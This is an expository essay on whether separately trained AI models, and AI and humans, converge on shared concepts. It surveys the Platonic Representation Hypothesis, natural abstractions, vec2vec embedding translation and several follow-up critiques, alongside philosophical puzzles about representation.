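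Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that separately trained AI systems are increasingly arriving at the same concepts. They hypothesize that neural networks converge on "a shared statistical model of reality" as they become larger and more capable, whatever their training goals and data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a lemon and a sentence about a lemon are like two shadows of one object, so a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text might both arrive at similar representations of it.

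### Comparing neighbours

Two models turn the same item into different lists of numbers, and the lists may differ in length. Huh and colleagues therefore compare which other items each model places nearest to a given item, rather than comparing the lists directly. They count how many of these nearest items the two models share.

Suppose we have photographs of five things, each with a caption. An image model sees the photographs and a language model reads the captions. The image model might group things by how they look, and the language model by what people write about them:

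| Item | Nearest item for the image model | Nearest item for the language model | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | tennis ball | lime | no |
| Lime | lemon | lemon | yes |
| Orange | lemon | lemon | yes |
| Tennis ball | lemon | tennis racket | no |
| Tennis racket | tennis ball | tennis ball | yes |

The models agree on three items out of five, so the score is 0.6. Two unrelated models would agree on about one item in four, because each item has four possible neighbours. In general, researchers look at the *k* nearest neighbours of each of *n* items:

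*score = (1/n) × the sum, over all items, of (the number of neighbours the two models share ÷ k)*

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than those that did badly. They then compared image models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they took the ten others that an image model represented most similarly, and checked how many of their captions were also among the ten nearest in a language model. The overlap was greater for language models that were better at predicting text, but it reached only 16%, compared with about 1% by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference between the models.

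Huh and colleagues argue that networks converge partly because a network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways of representing its data. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best of these, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Minsky similarly argued that problem-solvers will come across the same simple ideas, though Huh and colleagues apply the argument to much more complicated ideas.

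They also prove a result about an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. It concerns networks that learn to treat two things as similar if they appear together more often than chance would predict. If lemons appear in a tenth of all scenes and gin in a tenth, we would expect both in a hundredth of scenes by chance. If they actually appear together in a twentieth, that is five times as often as expected, and the network's measure of their similarity is the logarithm of five, plus a constant. In the idealised world, lemons and gin appear together as often in the pictures as in the descriptions, so a network of this kind will learn the same similarities from either.

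Colours give this some support outside the idealised world. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in photographs, and compared the results with the similarities language models had learned from text. Both roughly matched how people perceive colours, with orange between red and yellow. But many things don't have one picture that matches one description. Huh and colleagues point out that a sentence may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to photograph.

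### Why some concepts might be natural

John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives a different reason to expect convergence. Wentworth thinks only a small part of the information about most systems matters to anything far away from them. A mind that deals with a system from a distance can ignore the rest, so he expects many different kinds of mind to learn the same summaries. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis.

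*Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives the example of a gear. The atoms in one tooth are constantly rattling, but you can't use their motion to predict the motion of atoms on the other side. You can, however, find the gear's overall rotation by looking at any part of it, and use that to predict where all the other parts will be. An alien engineer would presumably want to keep track of the rotation too, whatever senses she had.

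Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem about translation. Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about two distant portions of a gas, but they may explain what they see with different hidden quantities. Alice uses temperature. When the gas has settled down, temperature meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know the temperature, the details of one portion tell you nothing more about the other. In symbols, *P(X₁, X₂ | T) = P(X₁ | T) × P(X₂ | T)*.
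- **Redundancy:** you can work out the temperature from either portion alone, so *T = f(X₁) = g(X₂)*.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's quantity will determine the temperature as long as it meets the first condition, however strange it is otherwise. Any connection between the two portions has to go through Bob's quantity, and both portions reveal the temperature, so the temperature must be recoverable from Bob's quantity. They also prove that Alice has this guarantee *only* if her quantity meets both conditions. Bob might use the complete state of either portion as his hidden quantity, so Alice's quantity has to be recoverable from each portion.

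If the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, its conclusion still holds approximately. This answers Quine's worry that two theories could make the same predictions and have nothing in common inside, at least for concepts like temperature. But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob observe the same things, divide them up in the same way and predict them equally well. It therefore doesn't cover Rescher's aliens, who differ from us mainly in what they study, or people who grew up with "grue", whose predictions differ from ours.

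When the theorem applies, Bob's quantity determines Alice's, but working out how may be hard. A rule that needed ten thousand measurements would still satisfy the theorem. Some systems also have no quantity that meets both conditions. The theorem therefore gives us good reason to expect aliens who study gases to have something like temperature, but much weaker reason to expect them to share our concept of inflation or a sacrament.

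### Translation without a dictionary

If two models organise things in nearly the same way, we might be able to translate between them without knowing which of their states correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, using models that turn a whole passage of text into a single list of numbers, called an embedding. Search engines use embeddings to find passages with similar meanings. Different models give the same passage quite different embeddings, and one model's embeddings are normally useless to another.

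The method, called vec2vec, works roughly like this:

1. Collect a million embeddings from each of two models, using different passages for each, and throw away the text.
2. Train a translator to turn the first model's embeddings into lists that another network can't distinguish from the second model's.
3. Penalise the translator if translating an embedding there and back changes it.
4. Penalise it also if it changes which embeddings are close together.

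The translator's training data never includes both models' embeddings of the same passage. To test it, Jha and colleagues translated the first model's embedding of a new passage and checked whether the nearest of the second model's embeddings came from the same passage.

| What they translated | Number of candidates | Correct matches, depending on the pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| Passages like those used in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
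| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–100% |
| Passages like those used in training, to or from a model trained on both images and text | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Guessing among 8,192 candidates would be right about 0.01% of the time, so the accuracy in the first row is far above chance. The result is slightly less impressive for models built on the same base network, since some of these were similar enough to match without any translation. On medical records, pairs built on different base networks got between 1% and 60% right. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues used the best of several attempts.

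You could see the tide when the fisherman said "gavo", but the translator had only the pattern of similarities to go on. It needed a huge amount of data to make up for this. In one test, it got 81% right with 50,000 embeddings from one of the models, but only 1% with 10,000.

The translator also relied on something like the principle of charity. It was trained to make the translated lists look like the second model's own. This method depends on the assumption that both models had been given similar material and organised it in similar ways. The assumption was safe here because all the passages were questions and answers based on Wikipedia. If one model had read only Wikipedia and the other only conversations between deep-sea animals, the same training might have produced a convincing translation that was completely wrong.

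### How much of the agreement survives?

Several studies have examined whether Huh and colleagues' evidence is as strong as it seems. Gröger, Wen and Brbić's *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that some similarity measures give larger models higher scores even when their representations have nothing in common. Larger models often represent each input as a longer list of numbers, which creates more chances for accidental similarity. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score by accident.

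To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, measured the similarity scores that resulted, and counted only similarity above that level. One common measure, centered kernel alignment, compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. Before the correction, its scores rose steadily with the ability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. They named this weaker hypothesis after Aristotle.

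In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested the agreement about neighbours with far more pictures. In a small collection, two models may agree only because it contains no closer match, as when the lime in our example had to go with the lemon. With millions of photographs, the lime's nearest neighbour could be another small green thing in the same light for an image model, and another caption about growing limes for a language model. When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

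This is still far above chance, which would be less than one in a million. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) also point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024, so the larger test is much stricter. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead, the score hardly changed. But the stricter test can't fully explain the low score, because pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. Image and language models do seem to disagree about fine details.

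Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared text with sound and with video. Longer captions brought image and language models closer together, but the improvement stopped after 100 to 250 words, so missing information was probably not the only problem. They also tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original study. Newer models that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge tests did not match the image model any better, although the old trend partly continued when models were ranked by how well they predicted ordinary text. They used a fixed set of image models for this comparison, which may have limited how high the match scores could go.

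One paper compares the models to animals that live in different perceptual worlds, and quotes Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. The comparison seems a little strong for systems that largely agree on what distinguishes a dog from a bus. A better one might be two people who have the same general categories but arrange their bookshelves differently.

Researchers also disagree about whether the convergence is only local. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links. More capable models shared more of these links, which suggested that their overall layouts converge too. But the trend flattened when the researchers also required the links to have similar lengths. Shi and colleagues then found that about 88% of the shared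 links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeated the old one.

Shi and colleagues also think Gröger and colleagues may have overcorrected. The correction for choosing the best pair of layers can remove a real trend along with a false one. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether models are converging on the same overall arrangement. The safest conclusion for now is that capable models share many broad groupings, but image and language models differ a good deal within them.

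### Is it the world or the training?

AI companies train many of their models on overlapping parts of the internet, using similar designs. Even perfect agreement between models would therefore not show that they share concepts because of how the world is. The agreement could come from their shared data and designs, just as two students may give the same answers because they read the same textbook.

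Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small models and varied how much training data they shared and how similar their tasks were. Increasing either usually made the models' representations more similar, and increasing both had the strongest effect.

One experiment by Li and colleagues resembles Rescher's argument on a small scale. They made pictures that each contained a coloured shape and a digit, and gave the same pictures to pairs of models with different or overlapping tasks. In some pairs, one model had to name the shape and the other the digit. At the other extreme, both models had to name the shape, the digit and the colour. The more tasks two models shared, the more similarly they represented the pictures, so seeing the same pictures was not enough to make models represent them alike when their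 tasks differed.

Huh and colleagues could accept this result, because they expect convergence only among systems that have to do many different tasks. They say a system built for one narrow purpose may not need a general picture of reality. Rescher could reply that a whole species might also have a limited range of purposes, even if that range was wide by its own standards.

The design of the networks may also matter. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 problems and found that untrained networks had an average CKA score of 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. The exact numbers may not mean much, because Gröger and colleagues found that this measure is inflated. But a high score can't be evidence of a shared picture of reality if networks can get it before they have learned anything.

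Usama and Chang also found that the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right, the opposite of what we would expect if they became similar by representing the world accurately. In mathematics, however, they were more alike on the problems they could solve, perhaps because there are fewer good ways to do arithmetic. The models were much more similar in the earlier layers, which take in a problem (a similarity score of 0.875), than in the later layers, which produce the answer (0.274).

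A more basic limitation is that all these systems learn from things people have made. People decided what to photograph, wrote the captions, and chose which pictures to post online. An image model and a language model therefore learn from different kinds of data, but both kinds reflect human interests. To test Rescher's view properly, we could train one system on sonar from the deep sea and another on measurements of the same water's chemistry, give them different things to predict, and keep human labels out of both. If they still developed similar concepts of a current or a vent, that would be much better evidence for convergence than another comparison of models using Wikipedia pictures and their captions.

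### Does the same arrangement mean the same thing?

We also can't infer that two models' internal states mean the same thing just because they are arranged in the same way. Five villages along a road might be spaced exactly like five notes on a scale, but the villages do not represent the notes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes a related point with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in your brain becomes active when you see a dog, and also when you see a horse in bad light. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and that you mistook the horse for one. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one should mean "dog, or horse in bad light", and you would not have made a mistake.

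A second model doesn't solve this problem. If it also has a state that is active for dogs and for horses in bad light, the two models agree perfectly, but we still can't tell whether both states mean "dog" or "dog or horse in bad light". We faced the same choice with "zorb", and asking a second speaker who gave all the same answers would not have helped.

Vec2vec provides better evidence than a comparison of shapes alone, because the tests check whether the translation picks out the right passage. Jha and colleagues also recovered some of what the passages said, such as a phrase about an "upcoming expense statement" from the translated embedding of an email about an expense report. These results show that both models carry information about the same passages, but they don't show that the models use it in the same way. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what each state does for the rest of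 the system, and at what counts as success or failure for the task. Researchers try to do this in experiments such as replacing Texas with California. They could run the same experiment on two separately trained models and see whether changing the matching states has the same effects.

### Will the gap with people close?

Even if AI systems share concepts with one another, they may not share them with us. Hewitt and colleagues discuss the view, which they call automatic convergence, that the difference between human and machine concepts will disappear as models improve. Its supporters can point out that language models once wrote barely coherent paragraphs and now write good poems and working programs, so they seem to have moved steadily closer to us.

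Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap could seem to narrow only while machines were catching up with us. They argue that machines that surpass us will probably widen it, because those machines will do things we don't yet know how to do. They mention the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, when the program's 37th move astonished experts. They suspect that the move was based on some general idea that people have not yet understood.

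This prediction is reasonable, but greater ability alone doesn't establish it. A machine can do something we can't without having any concept we lack, as a calculator does when it multiplies two thirty-digit numbers. Even the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis relied on connections between old ideas. Greater ability makes new concepts more likely, but we have to check for them in each case.

Hewitt and colleagues could also be right about people and machines while Huh and colleagues are right about machines. If capable systems are converging on an accurate picture of the world, they may all draw some distinctions that humans have never noticed. We could look for a state that no existing word describes, that predicts something important, such as which patients will recover, and that appears in systems with different designs and training data. An oddity of one network would probably not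 appear in the others, so a state like this would be a much better candidate for a real feature of the world that people have missed than a state found in only one network.
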